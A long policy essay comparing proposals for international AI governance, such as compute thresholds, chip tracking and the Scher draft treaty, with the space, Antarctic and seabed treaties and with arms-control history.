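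Airspace and the high seas offered opposite precedents for space law. A state has complete sovereignty over the air above its territory, so foreign military aircraft need its permission to enter. On the high seas, ships of any state may pass, and each ship remains under the authority of the state whose flag it flies. The Outer Space Treaty follows the high-seas model, although space looks more like airspace because both are overhead. No state owns any part of space, and a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it registers. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and cannot steer around countries, so a permission rule would have given dozens of governments a veto over almost every launch. The large physical differences between water and vacuum have no bearing on who should be free to pass.

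The difference between sea and space turned out to matter for wreckage. A wrecked ship usually sinks, and other ships sail over it. A dead satellite can stay in orbit for decades and break into fragments that threaten working ones. Freedom of navigation caused fewer problems at sea partly because most wrecks did not obstruct other ships. Mendenhall even argues for rejecting analogies from other domains in space law.

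The sea analogy worked for passage but badly for wrecks, which suggests testing each rule in a treaty separately instead of accepting or rejecting the treaty whole. A rule that makes each state answer for its companies does not depend on a boundary around a place, so AI's lack of one is no obstacle to it. But a right to inspect at any time is much less useful if inspectors cannot tell what they are looking at.

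### Analogies that do not need to match

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) offers defenders a different reply. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts most of the differences critics list: AI is software, companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and compliance is hard to check. Her main finding is that authors use the analogy for several purposes that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike.

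Nuclear history does offer concepts and warnings for governing AI. One paper adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, arguing that rival powers might hold back from a bid for dominance if each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. The Baruch Plan of 1946 serves as a warning. In it, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. An AI proposal that locks in one country's lead would probably look just as unfair to its rivals. And because statesmen once seriously discussed handing nuclear technology to an international body, people can propose something equally drastic for AI without sounding absurd.

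The commons treaties could serve the same purposes. The freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica gives negotiators the idea of setting a dispute aside without resolving it, and the seabed regime is a warning about creating an authority that a leading power refuses to join. But Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so her sample probably favours authors who found the analogy useful. She also acknowledges that a policy can be transferred directly only if the match is much closer. Her reply helps people who, like Harding, cite the treaties mainly as precedents, but those who want to copy institutions still have to answer the critics' objection.

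Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes the common claim that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. She writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreements about where the line was. Governments set their thresholds through political, legal and technical negotiation, and they adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available. Founding the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade after the Second World War.

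If Röhrlich is right, the lack of an obvious line in AI is a reason to expect long negotiations, but they need not fail. Nuclear negotiators, however, could argue about how far a country might enrich its uranium because inspectors can measure enrichment by taking a sample. A comparable agreement on AI would need a quantity that outsiders can check.

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that none is a complete model for governing it. A regime like the one for nuclear technology could suit AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and involves physical assets that governments can monitor and control. Governments would also have to agree that the risks are real. If the risks are minimal, looser, private governance like the internet's would be enough.

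The physical assets matter because secrets are hard to keep. Vermeer notes that leaks of nuclear secrets could not be undone, and that other countries could reach the same results through their own research anyway. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons therefore concentrated on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems. He expects the nuclear model to be of limited use for AI without comparable physical assets to control.

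Vermeer's most difficult case is AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop. If people could easily make dangerous models on general-purpose computers, it might be impossible to control the hardware effectively. Vermeer would then look to genetic engineering as a model. In the 1970s, researchers largely observed a voluntary pause on some experiments while they agreed on safety guidelines. That worked in a small community that shared a view of the risks, and he points out that AI developers promptly ignored a 2023 call for a pause. AI may fit two of his scenarios at once, since training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, while running a published one takes only a few.

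## The case that chips and data centres are AI's access points

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote in 2023 that nuclear weapons are tangible, and therefore countable, whereas "the essence of artificial intelligence is conceptual". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites that view but focuses on the tangible part of AI. Governments could apply their rules to the chips and data centres that developers need for training, much as the Antarctic Treaty requires notice of every expedition to Antarctica.

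Defenders of governing AI through chips and data centres call these access points chokepoints, meaning steps or inputs that an activity cannot avoid and that few actors control, so governments can enforce rules there. They concede much of what critics say about software. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for acting before a model is finished. A single copy of a trained model runs on so few chips that no regulator could find them all, and one use of a model can do harm far beyond where it runs, for example if it designs a pathogen and somebody shares the design.

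### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with the other inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. They rate compute high for detectability, excludability, quantifiability and the concentration of its supply chain, and rate no other input high for any of these. They liken compute to uranium, but each property can also substitute for something that the critics say only a place can offer.

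For AI, the ability to detect data centres takes the place of the ability to see activity in the open. Even in early 2024, an AI supercomputer could draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, in a building the size of several football fields that needed permits and a large grid connection. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site. Finding the building also does not reveal which models are inside.

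Officials can count chips, look up how fast each one runs and work out how large a training run the chips could support. A treaty can therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies, much as the Antarctic Treaty sets its boundary at 60° South. But negotiators would have to keep moving the threshold, unlike the line of latitude, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability.

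The concentrated chip supply chain is AI's equivalent of having few access points. A handful of factories make the chips used to train new models. Some steps in making an AI chip have only one supplier, and a competitor would need years and billions of dollars to catch up. By comparison, Sastry and colleagues note that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinate their nuclear exports.

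Excludability keeps the number of operators down. Whoever has a chip can physically stop others from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. In Antarctica, cold, distance and expense kept the numbers small without any government having to turn people away, but somebody has to decide who gets chips. Of the three commons treaties, only the seabed regime has such a gatekeeper, the Seabed Authority.

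Regulators could use these properties to track chips as nuclear inspectors track uranium, by recording who produces them, where they go and how their owners use them. Sastry and colleagues point out that the comparison is loose, because enrichment changes the uranium while training a model leaves the chip unchanged. They compare chips more closely to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, though centrifuges have far fewer uses.

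### The supply chain, step by step

**Lithography.** A lithography machine uses patterned light to print an AI chip's billions of transistors on a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. A regulator could license every sale and register each machine's location. It could also control repairs and spare parts, which would give the seller's government some influence long after delivery.

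ASML already faces restrictions on selling its most advanced machines to China. Its older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines may also be able to produce high-end chips, though less efficiently. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of those machines too, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters and Bloomberg.

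IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that the Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, his government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU. The narrowest point in the chain is therefore in a country that is not one of the two main AI rivals and that resists taking instructions from the United States.

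**Fabrication.** Nvidia designs most AI chips but does not own the factories that make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Most AI chips came from one generation of its technology, which probably only two or three plants could run. China has a smaller supply chain of its own. Inspectors at these plants could count the chips produced and compare the total with the plant's purchases of materials. This would help them catch chips that a factory makes but does not declare, which Sastry and colleagues call "ghost chips".

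AI chips have stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor, because a fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for this memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, far more memory than a phone has, and Scher and colleagues suggest using that difference to tell AI chips from other products of the same factories. A regulator could also compare memory deliveries with the number of AI chips that manufacturers declare, and a large surplus of memory would need explaining.

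In **packaging**, a manufacturer joins the processor and its memory on a common base. TSMC does much of this work as well. The AI chip is finished at this stage, so this is a sensible point to register it. Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry in which producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer, so that auditors can work out who last held a missing chip. How to give each chip an identity cheaply and without damaging it is still an open question. One idea is to use the tiny accidental differences between chips as a fingerprint.

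Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the large-scale data-centre capacity outside China and rent it to customers, while developers such as Meta and xAI also build their own. A regulator could require these operators to establish who their largest customers are, as banks must, and to report very large training runs. It could also order an operator to cut off a customer. Such an order would take effect at once, whereas a ban on selling new chips leaves existing ones running.

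Rules at these five steps would leave almost all other computing unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

### The Scher draft

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would stop progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. They say the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they offer the draft as an end goal, with smaller steps leading up to it. The draft shows in unusual detail what a treaty would look like if it relied on chips as the commons treaties rely on places.

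Under Article IV, developers could train a model using less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to hand over their code and data for review and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal. Training the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 36 times this limit. Because developers have already published many models that exceed it, the draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

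Under Article V, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a site that it has declared to the treaty's technical body. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, work on the same task or have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. The limit follows from the training thresholds. With low-precision arithmetic, an H100 can manage about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and for 16 of them the time to reach 10²² FLOP is

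10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁵ seconds, or about a week.

Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, about two years. Somebody with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore do some of the training that the treaty is supposed to monitor, but the training it bans would take too long to be practical.

Under the draft, large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a declared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. The draft relies on inspectors and technical devices to establish what the chips at a declared site are doing.

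Under Article VI, monitoring of new chips would begin in the factories that make processors and memory and continue until the chips were installed in a declared site. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but they would need the consent of an Executive Council to sell one another chipmaking machines, because a chip lasts only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country long after it had left the treaty.

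The draft also has to deal with a territorial dispute, because so much chip production is in Taiwan, which China claims. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Like the freeze on claims in Antarctica, this allows inspections without settling the territorial dispute.

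### Looser and shorter agreements

The 2025 draft is among the stricter proposals. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed recent proposals and found that most set a compute threshold, but the thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that face extra duties. Even if compute is easy to measure, negotiators may still disagree widely about where to set the threshold.

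Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional treaty". Crossing the threshold would be legal, but the developer would have to accept audits of its model, security and management. Government AI safety institutes would examine the model during training, and if they found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. The threshold would determine which models are audited, so setting it too low would lead to unnecessary audits, whereas under the Scher draft it would ban harmless models. The weak point is the institutes' judgement of risk, since Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to test a model's safety reliably.

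Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a limit on training compute like Scher and colleagues' as given and asks how it should end. He surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, none of them a commons treaty, and found that they mainly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave. None specifies the conditions under which it has achieved its purpose and can lapse entirely. For AI, he recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out what must be true before developers can safely go further. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end.

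| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above the threshold | Banned | Allowed if audits find the risk acceptable | Banned until the parties raise the limit |
| Level | 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval needed from 10²² | For AI safety institutes to set and revise | Left open |
| Control of hardware | Declared sites for all but small clusters, tracking of every new AI chip | Reports by cloud companies, checks on hardware sales, inspections | Assumes no sure way to halt another member's development |
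| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | Safety institutes judge the risk, states enforce | A new organisation proposes conditions, the parties accept or reject them |
| Duration | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades | No fixed term | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |

Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He bases that period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. A country outside the agreement that obtained enough chips to match the leaders would still need a data centre to house them. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice. Few states could have changed the situation in space within a year in 1967, but a chip agreement has to allow for rivals who can catch up within a few months.

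### Open places and closed supply chains

Unlike the commons treaties, which keep a place open, a chip treaty would work by shutting people out. Even the seabed regime, with its exclusive contracts, provides for other countries to share the proceeds. In the Scher draft, only members could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and as a last resort could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of any country that tried to build superintelligence, member or not. None of the commons treaties gives its members comparable power over outsiders.

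The draft also gives some members much more power than others. The Executive Council would start with only the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council could amend the treaty by consensus, while other members could only make recommendations. The Antarctic Treaty also has an inner group of members, but a country can join it by doing substantial research in Antarctica. The Council could admit more members, and Scher and colleagues expect that these might include states with special leverage over AI. The Netherlands and South Korea would have a strong case, since the treaty could hardly work without covering ASML's chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips.

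Scher and colleagues answer that excluded countries could join. Members could keep their chips, buy more and go on using existing AI, and the draft presents this access as a reward for accepting inspection. Non-members could still rent monitored chips over the internet unless members decided to stop them. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons similarly promise not to acquire them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

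That answer addresses the use of AI better than its production. A member with no chip factories would need approval from both the United States and China to import the equipment for one, and the draft also restricts research into better chips. Countries that make advanced chips would keep their lead while the treaty lasted. A government that had hoped to build its own chip industry might see little difference between the treaty and the export controls it already faces.

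Other proponents would therefore share some of the benefits. Sastry and colleagues discuss using control over compute both to restrict it and to redistribute it within and between countries. Scholefield and colleagues regard benefit-sharing and trade as the most promising incentives for joining. They describe a proposal in which an international body would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Benefit-sharing would make a chip treaty more like the seabed regime. But the Seabed Authority has not yet approved any commercial mining, so it offers little guidance on dividing large revenues.

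Defenders also argue that leaving AI alone would not keep it open. Scher and colleagues expect that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people at a private company would control superintelligence. Sastry and colleagues worry more about the regulators, warning that central control over compute could help governments suppress dissent or let powerful companies turn the rules to their own advantage. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls at least once a year and adding legal safeguards. They also describe a scheme that would require several parties to approve a very large training run with digital signatures before it could start. This would prevent any government from authorising a dangerous run alone, though it would also give each of them a veto over useful runs.

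Exclusion also carries a risk that a commons treaty does not, because a country that cannot buy chips can try to build its own supply chain, whereas no country can build another Antarctica. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). He has a commercial interest in saying so, because ASML expects about 20% of its sales this year to come from China. But Sastry and colleagues made the same point about export controls in general, and warned that a separate Chinese supply chain could eventually make compute less useful for governing AI.

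A second supply chain would do less damage if China was inside the agreement. An embargo against China fails once Chinese factories can replace the imports, but a treaty that China had joined could cover those factories, although inspectors would have more plants to visit and more chips to register. The current American controls may therefore weaken the chokepoints as a means of pressure on China without ruling out a joint register later, provided that China still saw a reason to open its plants to foreign inspectors.

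## Was it the place that made the treaties work?

Critics of the commons analogy and defenders of chip controls both assume that the older treaties worked because the places they governed had boundaries, few ways in and visible activity. Critics say AI lacks these properties, and defenders look for substitutes. Space offers a test of this assumption because negotiations over the same place had different results. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for space in 1967, but for the rest of the Cold War they failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons.

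### Two sides of dual use

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the prospects for arms control depend on the technology rather than its location. In their account, an agreement has to give each side enough information to catch the other cheating without exposing unrelated secrets. They say two characteristics of a dual-use technology determine how hard this is.

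Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is low, governments have to look more closely. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in German factories struggled to tell machine tools meant for weapons from ordinary ones, and one firm made artillery under cover of railway work. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. The more widely it is used, the more an inspector would learn beyond what the treaty covers. Someone who visits a drone factory to check for banned armed drones may also see the power systems that go into other products.

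Vaynman and Volpe rated distinguishability as high or low based on physical features, whether military and civilian versions have separate development processes, how their owners deploy them, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version. They rated integration separately for the military and civilian sides, based on the range of uses and cost. They rated 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. Five of these changed so much over time that they count twice, which makes 29 episodes. The ratings produce four groups, each with its own hypothesis.

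| Technology | Hypothesis | Episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, narrow use | Few obstacles to agreement | 2: space technology to 1970, long-range rockets from 1970 | Agreements on both |
| Distinguishable, wide use | Inspections risk secrets, but states can manage with few or none | 16, mostly conventional weapons | Agreements on 13 that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections; 3 say little, because victors imposed the limits |
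| Indistinguishable, narrow use | Close inspection is necessary and acceptable | 6, including nuclear, chemical and early biological technology | Agreements on those three; a 1964 missile freeze failed; 2 say little |
| Indistinguishable, wide use | A "dead zone" where agreements fail | 5: cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology from 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections |

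Few of the successful agreements concerned a commons. In the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the great powers limited the size of their warships without any inspectors. Heavy guns and thick armour made a battleship hard to mistake for a merchant ship, even while still in a national shipyard. Each party used its own intelligence tools to check on the others without entering their territory, a method diplomats later called national technical means.

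When governments did let inspectors check conventional weapons, they often limited what the inspectors saw by restricting where they could go. The Korean armistice of 1953, for example, let inspection teams count arriving weapons only at designated ports of entry. Boundaries and access points can therefore help even a treaty that doesn't cover a commons, because they keep inspectors away from other places.

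Long-range rockets are the closest parallel to space, because their rating also changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme as for its missiles, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known open pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

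Better spy satellites could also explain the change. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space launch facilities by 1962 and, in a 1971 estimate, stressed differences between the rockets rather than improvements in the cameras. That is reasonable evidence, though better pictures must have made the differences easier to see. With either explanation, the missiles were on national territory throughout, so their location doesn't explain the change.

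### Orbit before and after 1970

Observers could often tell what an early satellite was for from its orbit and launch site. Soviet and American spy satellites often flew over the poles, so that the Earth's rotation brought a new strip of ground beneath them on each pass. The United States launched its spy satellites from California, while most visible civilian launches left from Florida. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst found that anyone who knew the signs could usually identify the type of a Soviet satellite from public information. Operators also could not quickly switch a weather satellite in a fixed orbit to another use.

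Satellites also had only a few uses. The armed forces used them mainly to watch nuclear forces, give early warning of missiles and carry messages. Civilian use was largely for science and exploration. Satellites were expensive too. CORONA, the first American series of spy satellites, cost 850 million dollars in total.

Before settling their position on the Outer Space Treaty, American officials considered launch inspections and decided against them. They expected to detect any militarily significant number of nuclear weapons in orbit, and a 1966 assessment concluded that "it would be extremely difficult to conceal such a program". The military was less confident. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that verification might be difficult, but he still preferred to rely on the country's own means of verification rather than on international inspectors.

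The ease of identifying satellites does not fully explain why the treaty worked. American officials feared that if they asked to inspect Soviet launches, the Soviet Union would ask to inspect launches of American spy satellites. Inspection therefore already threatened important secrets in the 1960s, when Vaynman and Volpe rate integration as low. The treaty avoided that problem because neither side insisted on inspections. The early space case thus supports their argument about distinguishability better than their argument about integration.

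Officials also saw little reason for either side to cheat. A ballistic missile could deliver a nuclear warhead more cheaply and effectively than a satellite could, so a bomb in orbit would mainly serve to frighten people, which it could not do if it were secret. Officials accepted that countermeasures might hide a weapon from their sensors, but they judged that a handful of hidden weapons would not upset the strategic balance. The tracking system therefore only had to catch violations large enough to upset it.

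During the 1970s, satellites became harder to classify. The Global Positioning System came to serve soldiers and civilians with the same signals. Crews on space stations and the American Space Shuttle practised approaching other objects in orbit, and a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also approach it to disable it. The same problem affects removing debris from orbit today. A British-led mission in 2018 tested a net and a small harpoon for capturing debris, and either could in principle capture a working satellite.

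Armies also began to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies began to depend on them for shipping, surveying and communications. An inspector who examined a satellite for hidden weapons would now learn about capabilities that much of the country's military strength depended on.

### The anti-satellite talks

President Carter's administration opened talks with the Soviet Union in 1978 on banning anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the Space Shuttle as one. The Americans answered that the shuttle was a civilian vehicle, but could not find a way to prove it. The Americans also suspected that Soviet satellites might hide weapons. The talks stalled in 1979.

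Vaynman and Volpe's article lists a second failed negotiation in 1981–82, but what their appendix describes falls short of a negotiation. The Soviet Union proposed limits on weapons in space, including in draft treaties at the United Nations, and the United States rejected them. The Reagan administration explained its reasons in a 1984 report to Congress. It said that some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, which "makes it impossible to verify compliance" with a comprehensive ban. Inspections could help, it said, but would put sensitive information about American space systems at an unacceptable risk.

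New space talks followed a 1985 agreement to negotiate on space and missiles in parallel, but a further attempt to limit anti-satellite weapons failed in 1987–89. American officials thought a ban would need inspectors on the ground, and they would not accept the risk to their secrets. But they did agree to detailed inspections of missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and the START treaty of 1991.

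### Détente, parity and stakes

The end of détente does not explain the failure well, though some scholars blame it. That period of better relations collapsed when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, but disagreement over the shuttle had stalled the talks months earlier, and in June 1979 the same two governments signed the SALT II agreement on missiles. Relations were also improving quickly in 1987–89, and still no satellite treaty followed. Bad relations may have shortened the first talks, but they cannot explain why the two governments kept reaching treaties on missiles but not on satellites.

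Another possible explanation is parity, a rough balance of forces that makes both sides willing to stop. It may well have helped with missiles in the 1970s, but it doesn't fit the order of events in space. The Outer Space Treaty came before the Soviet Union caught up in long-range missiles, and the anti-satellite talks failed after it had. The argument is stronger if it refers to parity in anti-satellite weapons themselves. The Soviet Union was testing such weapons in orbit by the 1970s, while the United States first destroyed a satellite with its own new system in 1985. A government that is behind has a reason to refuse a ban until it catches up, however well inspectors can verify compliance.

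The difference in stakes is the hardest explanation to dismiss. The 1967 treaty banned a weapon that neither side much wanted. The later talks concerned a weapon with an obvious use, because each side's armed forces had come to rely on satellites that the other would want to destroy. Satellites also became harder to classify in the same decade that the stakes rose. Both changes happened partly because satellites became more capable, so the space case alone cannot show which mattered more.

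The Reagan administration also had plans for space that a ban would have obstructed. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, recount that the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov began to push for a treaty against weapons in space after the United States announced its Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983. That programme aimed to shoot down missiles, partly from orbit. A government that wants to remain free to put weapons in space can always say that a ban would be impossible to verify, so the 1984 report is not neutral evidence. The Carter talks are more persuasive, because that administration sought a verifiable ban and ran into the same difficulty.

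The things the parties tried to ban also changed. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit stayed in force when satellites became harder to tell apart, and nobody has shown that a party has broken it. Barentine and Venkatesan raise the possibility that major powers already have such weapons in orbit, but call it speculative at best. They also consider the treaty a weak instrument that depends on goodwill, though still the best available. It now has 118 parties. The ban's survival suggests that a ban can outlast the conditions under which governments agreed to it, at least while breaking it brings little advantage.

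### How much weight the coding can bear

Vaynman and Volpe assigned the ratings themselves, and they knew how each negotiation had ended. Their published codebook lets others check the reasoning, but raters must still use judgement to weigh the attributes. The ratings may also be circular, because some of the evidence that a technology was hard to distinguish comes from negotiators' complaints that it was.

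In the space case, the appendix is wrong that engineers adapted the CORONA spy satellite from a vehicle that NASA used in its Gemini programme. CORONA returned its first film from space in 1960, and Gemini did not fly until 1964. The example is meant to show how much work it took to turn a civilian spacecraft into a spy satellite, but the military design came first. The error does not change the rating, which rests mainly on orbits, launch sites and intelligence reports.

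The more serious weakness is the small number of cases. Only two episodes fall into the most favourable group, and both are halves of a technology that also appears elsewhere in the data. Only five fall into the dead zone. One of these produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which Vaynman and Volpe count as support for their theory because it lacks verification. That is defensible, but a theory is hard to refute if both a missing treaty and a weak one count as support for it.

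Vaynman and Volpe's data cover only weapons and weapons platforms, so they leave out semiconductors and high-performance computers. Vaynman and Volpe would rate both as indistinguishable and widely used, the combination they also expect of AI. They say that including such technologies would exaggerate the support for their theory, since states have had little interest in limiting them. Some forty states coordinate export controls on fast computers and chipmaking equipment through the Wassenaar Arrangement, however, so they go too far in adding that no international agreements limit these technologies. The study itself counts similar arrangements for missile and nuclear exports as arms control. Still, these controls restrict sales to outsiders and not what members may own, which is a different task from the one at which the anti-satellite negotiators failed.

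Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder when other things are equal, and they did not rate places. Their data can show that arms control does not need a commons. The data can also show that a boundary is not enough, since orbit had the same boundary problem and launch sites before and after 1970, but not how much a boundary helps when a treaty has one.

### What inspectors have found in Antarctica

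Antarctica seems to offer the best evidence for boundaries and visibility, because rivals there have used a right of inspection for decades. New Zealand, Australia and Britain carried out the first inspections in 1963, and the United States followed in 1964. American teams made more than a dozen inspection tours between then and 2020. A tour covers a few stations. In January 2012, American and Russian observers inspected three stations together, one run by New Zealand, one by Italy and one by France and Italy jointly. In February 2020, an American team visited a station that China was still building on Inexpressible Island.

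American inspectors have reported no weapons, military manoeuvres or banned nuclear activity. Since the 1991 environmental protocol, inspection teams from all countries have paid much more attention to fuel storage, waste and sewage, and have found plenty to criticise. The visits are probably most useful for this everyday supervision, because visitors can easily see problems that a host may overlook, such as a leaking fuel tank.

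The clean military record is harder to interpret. Inspectors may have deterred violations, or governments may never have wanted to commit any. The continent has more than a hundred facilities, and inspectors make only a few visits in most years, so they are unlikely to see a particular one in a given season. A government determined to hide something small could have taken that risk. Few had a motive, because an Antarctic base is far from any likely war and expensive to supply. The protocol's ban on mining has faced little commercial pressure for similar reasons.

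Some equipment would also be harder to inspect for than a hidden gun. Stations near the poles suit antennas that download satellite data, because satellites in polar orbit pass overhead many times a day. The same antenna can receive pictures for weather forecasters or for an army. Even with complete freedom of access to the building, an inspector would still need to know who receives the data and what they do with it.

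The boundary contributes in one way that Vaynman and Volpe's argument helps to explain. States can grant complete access to their Antarctic research stations with little risk because the stations contain so few of their military or industrial secrets. The Soviet Union could open its stations there to Americans in the same years that it refused to open its rocket factories, and the stations' isolation made this possible more than the boundary itself did.

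### A company that found another government

The deep seabed also has a boundary, though it is not fully charted, and a mining company needs a large ship to work there. If those facts were enough to make companies comply, the International Seabed Authority's rules should be secure.

The Authority reaches companies through the states that sponsor them, which works only if companies cannot choose a sponsor with weaker duties. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal advised that rich and poor sponsors have the same basic obligations, to prevent the spread of "sponsoring States of convenience", the seabed version of shipping's flags of convenience. But equal duties for members do not stop a company from turning to a government outside the Authority.

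In April 2025, President Trump ordered American officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. The officials act under the 1980 law, which Congress intended to apply only until an international treaty replaced it. The law is still in use because the United States never ratified the Law of the Sea Convention. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits, does not require a company to have a contract with the Authority.

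The Metals Company applied for two exploration licences in July 2025, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Both are for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. A combined application for exploration and commercial mining followed early in 2026, and NOAA published it in August, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026).

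NOAA then certified an exploration application from the company, a step that comes before a licence. The Center and another conservation group sued on 30 September, arguing that the agency had unlawfully withheld environmental studies and other documents from the public. Their suit concerns American procedure, and they do not ask the court to enforce the Authority's rules.

Other companies have followed. Mongabay's *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific's high seas now rival the area* (2026) found that companies had applied for or received US rights to part of the zone about half as large as the area the Authority has designated for mining. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026), a reprint of the same investigation, adds that most of these applications came within a year and a half, whereas the Authority has been issuing exploration contracts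 for 25 years. Some of the claims overlap with one another, with the Authority's contracts, and with areas it holds in reserve to benefit developing countries.

In June, NOAA found one of the newer applicants, the Canadian company Deep Sea Minerals, in "substantial compliance" (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). On 4 December, the company announced that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant (Deep Sea Minerals Corp., 2026). Neither finding is a licence, but both show that the American process is moving for more than one firm.

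American courts have put up some resistance to the Trump administration's seabed mining plans in waters under American control, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. *How the courts could still sink Trump's deep-sea mining plans* (Mulkey, 2026) reports a federal judge's ruling that officials broke the Endangered Species Act in planning a lease sale near Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands. According to the same article, the administration had already defied a judge by auctioning seabed near American Samoa. These cases show that a company that leaves an international regime still has to deal with domestic law, though how much that law restrains it depends on whether the government obeys its own courts.

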